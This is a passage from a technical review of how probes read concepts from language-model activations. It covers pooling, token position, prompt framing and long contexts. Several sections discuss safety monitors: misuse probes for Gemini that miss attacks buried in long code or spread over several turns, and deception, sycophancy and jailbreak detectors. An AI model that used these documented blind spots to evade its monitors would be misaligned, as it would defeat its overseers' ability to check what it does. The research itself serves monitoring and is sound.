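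The choice of token also matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness clusters to build a detector of unsafe requests. On jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, its accuracy with Qwen2 was 75 percent, against 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to flag unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) also starts from separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and fine-tunes models to couple them at positions in both the prompt and the response.

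### The jump at a paragraph break

Information about upcoming text can suddenly become readable. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for the topic of the next paragraph in the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They generated pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture. They copied the residual stream at each token within ten positions of the paragraph break into its own fresh run of the model, with an otherwise blank prompt, and let the model write. If the copied activations contain the next topic in a usable form, the new text should be about that topic.

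They wrote 64 continuations for each position and compared them with the real second paragraph, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average similarity over 20 pairs of topics was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break token and 0.65 after it. The last figure isn't surprising, because by then the model has begun the new paragraph. The jump at the break is more informative, because the break token is the same whatever the next paragraph is about.

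However, this method probably favours the break. Activations from the middle of a sentence are likely to make the model finish that sentence, even if they also contain the next topic, which a trained probe might find. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can miss information that is present, and that a plan may be spread over many tokens, which a search of single positions would not detect.

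Pochinkov and colleagues also replaced ordinary tokens near the real break with artificial breaks. Five tokens before the real break, an artificial one gave a similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens. Five tokens after it, the similarity was 0.31. Results varied a lot between tokens, and they conclude that inserting a break brings out the next topic only in some cases. In those cases, the model already had what it needed to represent the topic, but a probe at the ordinary token would have detected little of it.

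The paragraph break is also a useful place to apply a trained decoder. A linear map used the activations at paragraph breaks in text by Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, to predict a summary vector of the next paragraph, which a separate model turned back into text. The decoded text was about as similar to the real paragraph (0.55) as a continuation written after seeing the paragraph's first five tokens (0.50). Looking for such plans in the middle of paragraphs could have given far weaker results on the same text.

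### Four ways to pool

If researchers don't know which token matters, they can read all of them and combine the results. Suppose a text has T tokens, with activations a₁ to a_T at the chosen layer, and a linear probe gives each token the score s_t = w · a_t + b. The four common ways to turn these into one score S are:

- Last token: S = s_T
- Mean: S = (s₁ + … + s_T) / T
- Maximum: S = the largest of s₁, …, s_T
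- Attention: S = α₁s₁ + … + α_Ts_T, where α_t = exp(q · a_t) / [exp(q · a₁) + … + exp(q · a_T)]

Attention pooling learns the vector q along with w. It gives a high weight α_t to tokens that look informative, and the weights add up to 1. If q is zero, all tokens get the same weight and attention pooling becomes mean pooling.

Suppose five tokens score 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0. The last token gives 0, the mean gives 0.8 and the maximum gives 4. An attention probe that puts 90 percent of its weight on the third token gives 3.6. The maximum looks best here because the other tokens score exactly 0. In practice scores are noisy, and the largest of many can be high even when the concept is absent. The mean reduces the noise, but it also dilutes a signal at a single token, and more so in longer prompts.

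For a linear probe, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean activation, so researchers can average the activations first and train on one vector per text. This doesn't work for the maximum score, because the token with the highest score depends on the probe's weights.

### Which pooling works best

No method was best on every dataset when EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared probes on two small Gemma models at three layers each. Mean pooling generally beat the last token on the MOSAIC datasets, whose tasks include sorting bank customers' queries, news articles and jailbreak prompts into categories. The last token generally did better on datasets from an older study, Neurons in a Haystack.

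EleutherAI also tested attention probes with a learned preference for earlier or later tokens. In principle, such a probe could copy last-token pooling by putting all its weight on the last token. With eight heads, each with its own weights over the tokens, the attention probe mostly beat mean pooling on MOSAIC. With one head, the results were mixed. On Neurons in a Haystack, the results were noisy, and attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes.

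As with probes that read many layers at once, a more flexible probe isn't always better, so a negative result from an attention probe doesn't rule out a signal at the last token. Mean probes also did better when trained with the optimiser LBFGS than with AdamW, so part of any gap between pooling methods may come from the training method.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best method depends on where in the text the evidence is. They probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours, using an attention probe as well as logistic regression and difference-of-means probes, each with last-token and with mean pooling. One set of probes judged whether a conversation was high-stakes, for example because lives might be at risk. On real conversations unlike the training data, the three probes that read every token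 scored between 0.737 and 0.774, while the two last-token probes scored 0.686 and 0.687. The stakes of a conversation depend on the whole situation, so the evidence is spread over the text.

For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, the order reversed. The last-token probes did best, with a top score of 0.879 on a new domain, and the two mean-pooled probes did worst. All the replies followed the same pattern, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany," and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over the tokens diluted the difference. The attention probe stayed close to the best because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one example it put 38 percent of its weight on the word that repeated the user's claim.

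The deception probes came closest to a negative result. They were trained on statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. On two new datasets combined, logistic regression scored 0.722 with mean pooling but 0.571 at the last token, which would look like guessing in a small study. A difference-of-means probe, also at the last token, scored 0.696, so much of the shortfall came from the fitting method or from how well each probe generalized to new data.

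Which tokens are included also matters. In the high-stakes data, template tokens made up 53 percent of a typical training example and were identical in both classes. Bajwa and Poesio left them out because they were diluting the average. Dropping them automatically is risky, though, because the right choice depends on the concept. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal was easiest to see at a template token.

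### Carrying a probe from the last token to the others

Researchers sometimes train a probe once, at the last token, and then run it over every token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested this for two concepts, the truthfulness of an answer and the sentiment of a review, in three models. At the last token, the probes' AUCs were between 0.957 and 0.983. When the study scored every token with the same probe and kept the highest score, AUC fell in all six cases, by 0.043 to 0.101. It fell most for truthfulness in Qwen and Gemma.

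Activations at intermediate tokens differ in mean and spread from those at the end of a text, so a direction that separates two classes at the end may separate them poorly in the middle. Taking the maximum score across tokens may also contribute to poor separation, since it favours stray high scores. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, for example, last-token truth probes confidently classified words such as "the" and "city" early in a sentence, before it had claimed anything.

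The study also tested mean pooling, fitting a new direction to the averaged activations. For truthfulness, this was worse than using the last token by 0.007 to 0.016. For sentiment, it was better by 0.006 to 0.015, though none of the gains were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sentiment runs through a whole review, which may be why averaging does no harm there.

The study shows that scanning a text with a probe trained elsewhere is a weak test of the other positions. A 0.10 loss in AUC wouldn't hide a signal as strong as the ones in this study, but it could hide one whose AUC at the last token was only 0.62. Ruling out the concept at other tokens would require a probe trained on those tokens. The study doesn't show that every-token probes are worse in general, because it did not fit a direction on all the individual tokens.

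### Pooling changes the layer profile

The choice of tokens also affects which layers seem to hold a concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention a concept, such as white bears, and kept only the cases where it obeyed. They trained probes for 17 categories of concept at every layer and compared each probe's output (between 0 and 1) on the obeyed prompts with its output on similar prompts that left the concept out.

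At the last token, the difference rose within about the first four layers, peaked at 0.278 at layer 3 and then shrank in deeper layers. When the prompt asked for the concept instead of forbidding it, the probe's output stayed high through the middle and later layers. Someone who probed only the last token in the middle layers could have concluded that forbidding the concept had largely removed it.

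With mean pooling over all tokens, the difference peaked at 0.632 at layer 1 and stayed high in nearly all layers. With pooling over only the tokens associated with the concept, it reached 0.810 at layer 4. In both cases, the probes easily detected a concept whose signal had weakened at the last token.

But the mean includes the tokens of the instruction, which names the forbidden concept. A probe that detects the words "white bear" will score highly on the mean whether or not the model does anything further with the idea. Ramnauth and Scassellati also tested prompts that described the concept without naming it, and scores were still raised under every type of pooling. Detecting the name can't explain those scores, though the probe could still be detecting related words in the description. Probing the last token tests what the model has carried forward to the end of the text, while probing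 the mean tests what is present anywhere in it.

A layer chosen with one kind of pooling may be wrong for another. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, chose the layer for each behaviour with a mean-pooled probe and then used it for all their probes, including the last-token ones, so some of the weak last-token scores may be due to the choice of layer. Ruling out a concept requires repeating the layer sweep for each way of reading the tokens.

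### When the position hardly matters

The choice of token matters less when the model has already gathered the relevant information at the token the probe reads. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, gave models stories in which someone causes harm, had them reason step by step, and asked how far each person was responsible or to blame. Their main probes read the position from which the model predicts the word that states its verdict. Linear probes there could predict whether the person had acted intentionally and whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm, with balanced accuracy approaching 90 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models. At most layers in those three models, the probes did better than a baseline that used only the words of the story. The model has read the whole story and written out its reasoning before it reaches this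 position, so a single token can combine a lot of evidence.

Two positions can also give nearly the same result. For Llama 3 on trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues' probes scored 0.81 at the last generated token and 0.83 at the exact answer, so either position would have led to the same conclusion. Probes on the token immediately after the exact answer did about as well as probes on the answer itself, so a probe doesn't have to read exactly the right token.

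However, the same comparison on the same trivia dataset gave 0.71 and 0.85 for Mistral. So if token position hardly matters in one model, that is only weak evidence that it hardly matters in another, even for the same concept and questions.

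## Does the model form the concept only when the prompt calls for it?

A study can probe every layer and token of its prompts and still miss a concept, because the model may form some concepts only when a prompt requires them. Other information may be stored with a word and be readable wherever the word appears.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated the two for spelling. Spelling suits this purpose because the right answer is known for every word and a model receives tokens rather than letters. They tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eleven tasks, such as naming a word's last letter or counting how often a letter occurs in it. Each task had about 800 examples, built from English words of three to nine letters.

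Acharya and colleagues put each word in a neutral sentence (such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.') and in a question for the model to complete (such as 'The word "cat" has this many letters.'). They trained the same kind of linear probe on the word's own tokens in the neutral sentence and on the answer position, the last token of the question prompt. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each model and tested only on words the probe had not trained on. The baseline was the best predictor that uses only simple facts about the word, such as its length or the set of letters in it, excluding any fact that settles the answer, such as length when the task was word length.

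### Letters stored with the word

The probe could read the word's last letter in the neutral sentence. At the word's last token, it beat a baseline of 0.547 in all 16 models, by 0.314 on average. About 73 percent of this margin was already present in the embeddings, before any processing. Probes for the first letter and the most frequent letter also beat their baselines in every model.

Some of this may not be knowledge of spelling. A new word can end in a token that also ends some of the training words, such as "ing," and the probe could learn to associate that token with the letter g. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) ruled out this shortcut in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* by probing words that are each a single token. A linear classifier couldn't extract the letters from the embeddings. A small neural network predicted the first letter with over 80 percent accuracy in three of four models,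 but did worse on later letters. Probes on later layers were nearly perfect, but the model was already spelling the word out in those prompts.

### Word length

Word length gave a very different result. The table shows how far the probes were above or below the baseline, averaged over the 16 models. In half the runs, three worked examples came before the question, or three other neutral sentences came before the neutral sentence.

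| Property and prompt | Baseline | Word's last token, neutral | Mean over word's tokens, neutral | End of neutral sentence | Answer position, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter, no examples | 0.547 | +0.314 | +0.177 | +0.115 | +0.356 |
| Last letter, three examples | 0.552 | +0.296 | +0.157 | −0.004 | +0.393 |
| Word length, no examples | 0.363 | +0.003 | −0.048 | +0.029 | +0.193 |
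| Word length, three examples | 0.351 | +0.019 | −0.018 | +0.062 | +0.383 |

With no examples in the prompt, the probe for word length scored at its baseline at the word's last token (+0.003) and below it when averaged over the word's tokens (−0.048). At the answer position, after the question was asked, it scored +0.193 without examples and +0.383 with three. A researcher who studied only neutral sentences would have reported that these models represent word length weakly or not at all.

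The baseline matters for reading these numbers. With three examples, the probe was right about 37 percent of the time at the word's last token and 73 percent at the answer position, while always guessing the commonest length would be right 18.5 percent of the time. So the word's tokens did contain some information about length, but no more than the set of letters in the word gives. (A word with seven different letters must have at least seven letters.)

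When the prompts contain no examples, the neutral sentence and the length question are identical up to and including the word. The activations at the word's tokens are therefore the same in both, and the whole gain arises after the word. Since the word's tokens already determine its length, the question only made the length readable.

The result at the word's tokens also depends on what comes before the word. In a follow-up, starting the prompt with "In the word" instead of "The word" raised the length probe's accuracy at the word's last token by 0.063. Placing the question before the word raised it by another 0.089, with an increase in all 16 models.

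*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found length information much earlier in a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used text with a fixed line width, where the model has to predict when a line will end. This calls for counting characters, even though the prompt contains no question. The average embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters lie along an orderly curve, and after layer 1 a linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985.

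The two findings can be reconciled. Lines in the study were up to 150 characters long, and the model estimates the character count well by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correcting for long and short tokens. A set of classifiers trained to predict the same count had a typical error of five characters, which is small for a line but too large to distinguish a five-letter word from a seven-letter one. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged over many tokens of each length, which reveals patterns too faint for a probe trained on a few hundred words to detect.

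### Whether the question has to name the property

Perhaps any question about a word would make its spelling readable. To test this, Acharya and colleagues probed for one property when the question in the prompt was about another. They also used a prompt with no question, 'Consider the word "cat". The answer is'.

For the last letter, probe accuracy at the end of the prompt was 0.241 higher with the right question than with the neutral sentence. Calling for an answer accounted for 22 percent of this gain, and asking about the wrong property added another 8 percent. The remaining 70 percent required asking for the last letter. The share that required the right question was 71 percent for naming the letter at a given position, but only 47 percent for word length and 40 percent for the most frequent letter. These shares compare the best accuracy under each prompt, which could come from different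 layers.

The wording of the question matters much less for harmfulness. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added an instruction after the user's message and probed the instruction's last token in three open models. The probe was tested on datasets it had not been trained on. Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised AUC by 0.038 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.032 in Gemma-4-12B. Asking it to classify the message as A or B, without explaining the letters, gave similar gains (0.036 and 0.027). An unrelated sentence made almost no difference in Llama. On two datasets the instruction raised Llama's AUC by about 0.10, but the probe already scored about 0.80 without it. These models seem to form a concept of harmfulness without being asked, and the instruction makes it somewhat easier for the probe to detect.

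Adding a question to the prompt can help a probe by making the model gather information already present at earlier tokens, or by bringing out information that until then existed only in the weights. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, prompted a version of GPT-4o with added questions, such as whether a passage contains violence. Last-token probes did better with the question, especially when training data was limited. But probes that pooled sparse autoencoder features over the tokens, with no question added, did about as well given enough data. Pooling can only use what is already readable at some token, so Tillman and Mossing suggest that information held only in the weights may not help much with monitoring.

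The same comparison can help explain a negative result. If adding a question makes the concept readable, the next step is to train a pooled probe on the text without the question. If that probe also succeeds, the original search probably covered the wrong tokens. If it fails, the model may form the concept only when asked, though the pooled probe could also have missed a weak signal.

### Larger models gain more from the question

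In Acharya and colleagues' models, the gain from asking grew with model size on all four tasks where most of the signal depended on the question. For the last letter, without worked examples, it rose by 0.126 for every tenfold increase in parameters, or about 0.17 from the smallest model to the largest. The growth came from the second half of the layers, with none in the first quarter. The information stored at the word's own tokens didn't grow reliably with size. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for the last letter did worse at the answer position than at the word's tokens (0.257 against 0.307 above the baseline), but in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it did better (0.434 against 0.344).

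One task asked for the letter that comes just before a given letter in a word. The probe beat its baseline in only 3 of the 16 models without worked examples, and in 8 with three examples. In both cases, the gain from asking for the letter grew with model size. A negative result from a small model may therefore not carry over to a large one, particularly if the probe read an answer position.

Trends with model size can depend on how the prompts are worded, though. Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models represent more clearly that they are being tested. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote 36 pairs of framings that presented the same tasks either as a test or as ordinary use, and built a probe direction from each pair. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 among pairs that differed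 only in how they framed ordinary use. Acharya and colleagues' trend is better supported, because it appeared in four tasks, with and without examples, and within model families. They also trained a new probe for each prompt instead of reusing one direction. But their main trend comes from one wording of each question, so other wordings might give a different slope.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also change the activations at the answer position. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after this stage on tasks about who wrote a text. Post-training left the activations at the text's own tokens essentially unchanged where the test was informative, but reorganised those at the answer position. Probes at the answer position transferred only partly between the two versions, and in one case hardly at all. A negative result at a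 base model's answer position is therefore weaker evidence about its chat version than a negative result at the text's tokens.

### Counting letters, and how examples can inflate a baseline

A probe can also appear to fail because of how researchers chose the examples. In one task, Acharya and colleagues asked models how often a given letter occurs in a word. At first, the probe at the answer position beat its baseline in only 2 of the 16 models, which looks like good evidence that most of them don't represent the count.

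This happened because the researchers had balanced the examples by the correct count. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so long words tended to have high counts. Word length alone predicted the correct count 43.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.1 percent for always guessing the most common count. Length and the set of letters in the word together predicted it 67.6 percent of the time, and that became the baseline. A probe can use these clues too, but only to the extent that it can read them from the activations, whereas the baseline uses their exact values.

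The researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each combination of length and count, but the baseline stayed at 61 percent. The letter in the question was now a clue to the count, because about half the examples with a count of three asked about the letter e. The number of repeated letters was a stronger clue, since a word with no repeated letter can only give a count of one.

They then kept only words whose length exceeds their number of different letters by two. For each combination of length and count, they chose the letter to ask about at random from the letters that occurred with every count at that length. For example, "puppet," "letter" and "eleven" all have six letters, four of them different, but contain the letter e once, twice and three times. Length, the amount of repetition and the letter asked about therefore no longer help predict the count.

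The baseline fell to 40.4 percent, and the probe now beat it in 14 of the 16 models when the prompt included three worked examples and in all 16 when it included none. The first result came from the same models, but on a dataset where word-level clues predicted the answer too well for the probe to show anything more.

A weak baseline causes the opposite mistake. With three examples, the probe at the end of the neutral sentence seemed to keep half of the last-letter signal it had under the question when the baseline was the most common answer, but it kept none when the baseline was a predictor that sees only the word. The probe had picked up the word's length and set of letters, which are enough to beat guessing the most common answer.

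### If a concept forms only on demand, is it absent the rest of the time?

One could reply that the negative result for word length was correct. If the model computes a word's length only when the prompt requires it, the length is absent from the model's representation of the neutral sentence, and a probe should find nothing there.

Experiments on arithmetic suggest that models can put off a computation until it is needed. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers to solve in one step. For nearly half of its layers, they replaced the activations at each token with averages from other sums that contained the same token, so no token had information about the others in the sum. They then let only the last token read the rest, for two layers. The altered model still solved 99.5 percent of the sums that the original had solved. It therefore didn't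 need to compute the first partial sum at an earlier token, though the unaltered model may still do so.

Whether the reply succeeds depends partly on what "having" a concept means, and philosophers have long debated a similar question about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief contrasts representationalists, who think a belief requires the right internal representation, with dispositionalists, who think it consists in being disposed to act and react in certain ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a related distinction between an occurrent belief, which is at the front of someone's mind, and a standing belief, which isn't. By analogy, a model that would give the right length if asked has something like a standing grasp of it, even when no activation shows it. That grasp matters for knowing what the model can work out, but finding out whether the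 concept influenced one of the model's replies requires looking at the activations on that reply.

The reply is a defense of only one of the four claims of absence, the claim that no site holds the concept on these inputs. The claim about only the probed sites needed no defense. The reply doesn't help the claims that the model never forms the concept or cannot form it, because the model does form it on the question prompt.

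The claim that a model forms a concept only when the prompt calls for it may be true only of the form of the concept that the model can use. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models worked examples of tasks such as finding antonyms. A linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from tokens throughout the prompt. But when the researchers copied activations into a prompt without examples, the model did the task reliably only if the activations came from certain tokens, above all the colon just before an answer. So a concept can remain detectable between the tokens where the model has it in a form that can drive its behaviour.

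The rescued claim also requires that the concept be absent from the sites nobody probed. Acharya and colleagues caution that a failed linear probe at one position doesn't rule out a signal elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. In the neutral sentence, they probed the word's own tokens and the final token, but not the closing quotation mark or the words "appears in this sentence." They also trained no nonlinear probes on the word's tokens. A signal at the quotation mark is quite possible, since it is the first token after the word and can gather information from all of it.

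## Does a negative result on short prompts hold for long ones?

A negative result on short prompts doesn't reliably hold for long ones. Text added after a passage leaves the activations at that passage unchanged, but text added before it can change them. Extra context can therefore cause the model to form a concept that it doesn't form on a short prompt, as a question about a word's length can. It can also change which direction in the activations represents a concept, or make the few tokens that reveal the concept hard to find among hundreds of thousands of others.

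If a probe has found nothing on short prompts, running it on long ones tests very little, because the probe never learned to detect the concept. The researcher has to train a new probe on long prompts. A probe that works on short prompts but fails on long ones also causes confusion, because the failure looks like evidence that the concept is missing on long prompts.

### Representations that need enough context

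Some representations build up gradually as the model reads. Lepori and Linzen's group tested this with a task that Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. The task assigns common, unrelated words to the squares of a grid that the model never sees. The prompt lists the words that a random walk over the grid passes through. The ordinary meanings of the words don't show which words are neighbours on the grid, so the model can only learn this from the walk.

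*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on the task. It averages each word's activations over a 50-token window and checks whether words that are far apart on the grid also have activations that are far apart. The match generally improved as the walk got longer. For some combinations of model and grid, it formed early and then degraded, so a study that tests only one long length could also miss it.

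The result also depends on which tokens are probed. After the walk, Lepori and colleagues added worked examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two squares down." Activations for the same words reflected the grid less faithfully in these examples than in the walk. The models also struggled to apply the rule, although they did much better when the prompt spelled out the grid.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) varied prompt length from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Each prompt traced a walk through 36 words arranged on a 6-by-6 grid. Near the start of the walk, Gemma 2 27B gave neighbouring and non-neighbouring words similar scores as the next word. After a long walk, it gave neighbours clearly higher scores. The path that the activations traced from word to word also became straighter in layers 15 to 25, and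 the straightening grew with the gap between the two scores.

Part of the early absence is due to the prompt rather than the model. A 6-by-6 grid has 60 links between neighbouring squares, and a walk of 64 words takes only 63 steps, many of which retrace earlier links, so the prompt hasn't yet shown the whole grid. A negative result at that length is correct for the short prompt but may not hold for the long one.

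In a harder version, each square of a smaller grid had four related words, and the walk showed one of them at random. The researchers left some pairs of words out of the context. After a long walk the model still predicted these pairs, so it had inferred something about the hidden grid and was not just copying pairs it had read.

Straightness is an indirect measure, though, and it can also give negative results. Hosseini and colleagues also gave the model worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, and kept only the cases it answered correctly. The activations at the answer didn't become steadily straighter as the number of examples grew, so straightness gave no clear sign of learning from context here, although it had in the grid task.

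### Misuse probes on million-token prompts

Some probes that work well on short prompts fail on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of the 3,175 training prompts were short, whether they were attacks or harmless.

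To test the probes on long prompts, the researchers took harmful requests from outside the training data and placed them before, after or among whole code repositories. They also built harmless long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, from ordinary coding questions and repositories. Each probe flagged a prompt when its score passed a threshold the researchers had set on short prompts.

| How the probe pools tokens | Training prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
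|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | Short | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Short | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Short and long | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | Short | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest 10-token window | Short | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The five probes perform about the same on short attacks. On long ones, the mean-pooled probe missed nearly everything, and the ordinary attention probe also performed poorly. A researcher with only those two probes might have concluded that Gemini doesn't represent a harmful request once enough code surrounds it. But an attention probe also trained on long prompts missed only 1.34 percent of the long attacks, so the information was readable at the same layer.

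The probe in the last row trained only on short prompts, and it missed just 3.03 percent. It takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. Its success means that the activations at the harmful requests' own tokens were still much like those in short prompts. When the request comes at the start of the prompt, later tokens cannot change its activations. The other probes' loss in performance therefore came mostly from how they pooled the tokens.

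A probe that looks for a short stretch of text is well suited to these attacks, because the researchers pasted a complete harmful request into unrelated code. An attack whose purpose becomes clear only from pieces scattered over the prompt would be a harder test. The probes did worse on attacks that escalate over several turns of conversation, where the attention probe with long training missed 29.34 percent. Good results on long documents don't imply good results on long conversations, or vice versa.

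### How length dilutes a signal

Suppose an attack consists of 100 tokens that each score 1, and every other token scores 0. The mean score is 0.1 in a 1,000-token prompt and about 0.0001 in a 900,000-token prompt. A threshold of 0.05 on the mean would detect the attack in the shorter prompt but miss it in any prompt longer than 2,000 tokens.

Lowering the threshold for long prompts doesn't solve the problem, because real harmless tokens don't all score exactly 0. Suppose instead that their scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the attack tokens vary as much around 1. The mean of T scores then has a standard deviation of 1/√T, while the attack raises the mean by 100/T. The attack therefore stands out by

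(100/T) ÷ (1/√T) = 100/√T standard deviations.

The separation is 3.2 standard deviations at 1,000 tokens and 0.1 at 900,000. Choosing the best threshold doesn't help, because the AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.53. A study with a few hundred long prompts couldn't distinguish an AUC of 0.53 from chance. The separation is probably even smaller in practice, because scores within a prompt aren't independent and differences between codebases shift the mean.

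Attention pooling can give more weight to the attack, but long prompts still dilute it. Suppose the learned score, which is exponentiated to give the weights, is 5 higher at each attack token than elsewhere. Each attack token then gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. A hundred attack tokens hold 94 percent of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 1.6 percent in a 900,000-token prompt. To keep 94 percent, the gap would have to grow from 5 to about 12. Training on short prompts does little to encourage a gap that large, because a gap of 5 already works well on them.

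### The price of taking the maximum

Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but each extra token is another chance for a stray high score. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a harmless 1,000-token prompt sets off a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt does so 59 percent of the time. Keeping false alarms on the long prompts to 1 percent would require a per-token rate of about one in 90 million. Even 8,000 harmless prompts of 1,000 tokens contain only 8 million tokens, too few to measure a rate that low.

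The Gemini results show the same pattern. One probe added up the highest token score along each of 20 learned directions. It missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82.14 percent of the harmless long prompts, against 1.12 percent of the harmless short ones. The same design with fewer directions flagged 7.76 percent of the harmless long prompts and missed 0.4 percent of the attacks. Averaging over ten-token windows works better because one stray score has less effect.

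A high false-alarm rate can also lead to a mistaken negative result. If nearly every long prompt scores above the threshold, the probe flags prompts whether or not they contain the concept. Someone who looks only at overall accuracy may conclude that the probe failed to find the concept, when the problem is that the threshold suits prompts of a different length.

Training on long prompts is the more direct solution, but it raised training costs 22-fold in the Gemini study. The activations of all the long prompts didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to build a system that moved them in and out during training. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, each stored in two bytes, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up about 7.4 gigabytes. A sweep over 32 layers would take about 236 gigabytes per prompt. These storage demands may lead researchers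 to test long prompts with a probe trained on short ones. Planting the concept at a known place and storing only the activations near it takes less storage, but it doesn't test the tokens left out.

### Directions that move during a conversation

In the Gemini study, probes trained on short prompts could still recognise the concept at the right tokens. Over a long conversation, the direction a probe relies on can come to represent something different from what it did at the start.

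Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and ran each one twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the model's answer and once with "No." Using general questions on science and similar topics, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer token to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. They then placed the same kinds of question at different points in a conversation and applied the probe there.

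To summarise the results, they used a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (probe score of the factual answer − probe score of the non-factual answer)

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the non-factual one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. The probe mostly ranks the answers correctly if the margin is positive, doesn't separate them overall if it is near zero, and mostly ranks them the wrong way round if it is negative.

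A short prompt was enough to turn the margin negative. When Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers, the probe scored non-factual answers as factual. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So the researchers trained a more robust probe on general questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, and used it for the main experiments.

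In one conversation, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. In both, the sturdier probe still ranked answers to general questions correctly, but its margin became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own accuracy changed similarly, falling from 77.8 percent to 0 on the chakra questions but only from 99 to 95 percent on general questions.

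Length alone doesn't explain the flips. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margin, although the researchers had asked for ten pages. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with each change of side. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to the model's role rather than to a change in its knowledge. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so stable probe results in a small model are poor evidence of stability in a larger one.

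For a fixed probe, a complete flip gives an AUC far below 0.5, which a careful researcher would notice. A partial flip is easier to miss. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of general and topic-related statements. The general ones score +1 when true and −1 when false, and the topic-related ones do the reverse. A random true statement then beats a random false one a quarter of the time, ties half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. This looks like a negative result, even though the probe perfectly separates true from false statements within each group. Scoring each topic and each stage of the conversation separately would reveal the flip.

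Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, because each needed its own questions. They also tried an unsupervised method, which looks for a direction along which the answers "Yes" and "No" to the same question get opposite truth values. It usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation, and it sometimes failed even on general questions. These tests show that directions found in an empty context can mislead later in a conversation, but not whether a new probe, trained on topic-related questions inside the conversation, would still tell true answers from false ones.

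### Carried-over and refitted probes

When a probe trained on one kind of input fails on another, the concept may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the probe's weights don't detect. Training a new probe on the second kind of input helps to tell these two cases apart.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They tested each kind of probe on data like its training data and on four increasingly large shifts away from it, such as training on summaries and testing on questions. Their score is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers by reliability and 0 for guessing.

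The table shows the results for a small neural network that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the answer's tokens.

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
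| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

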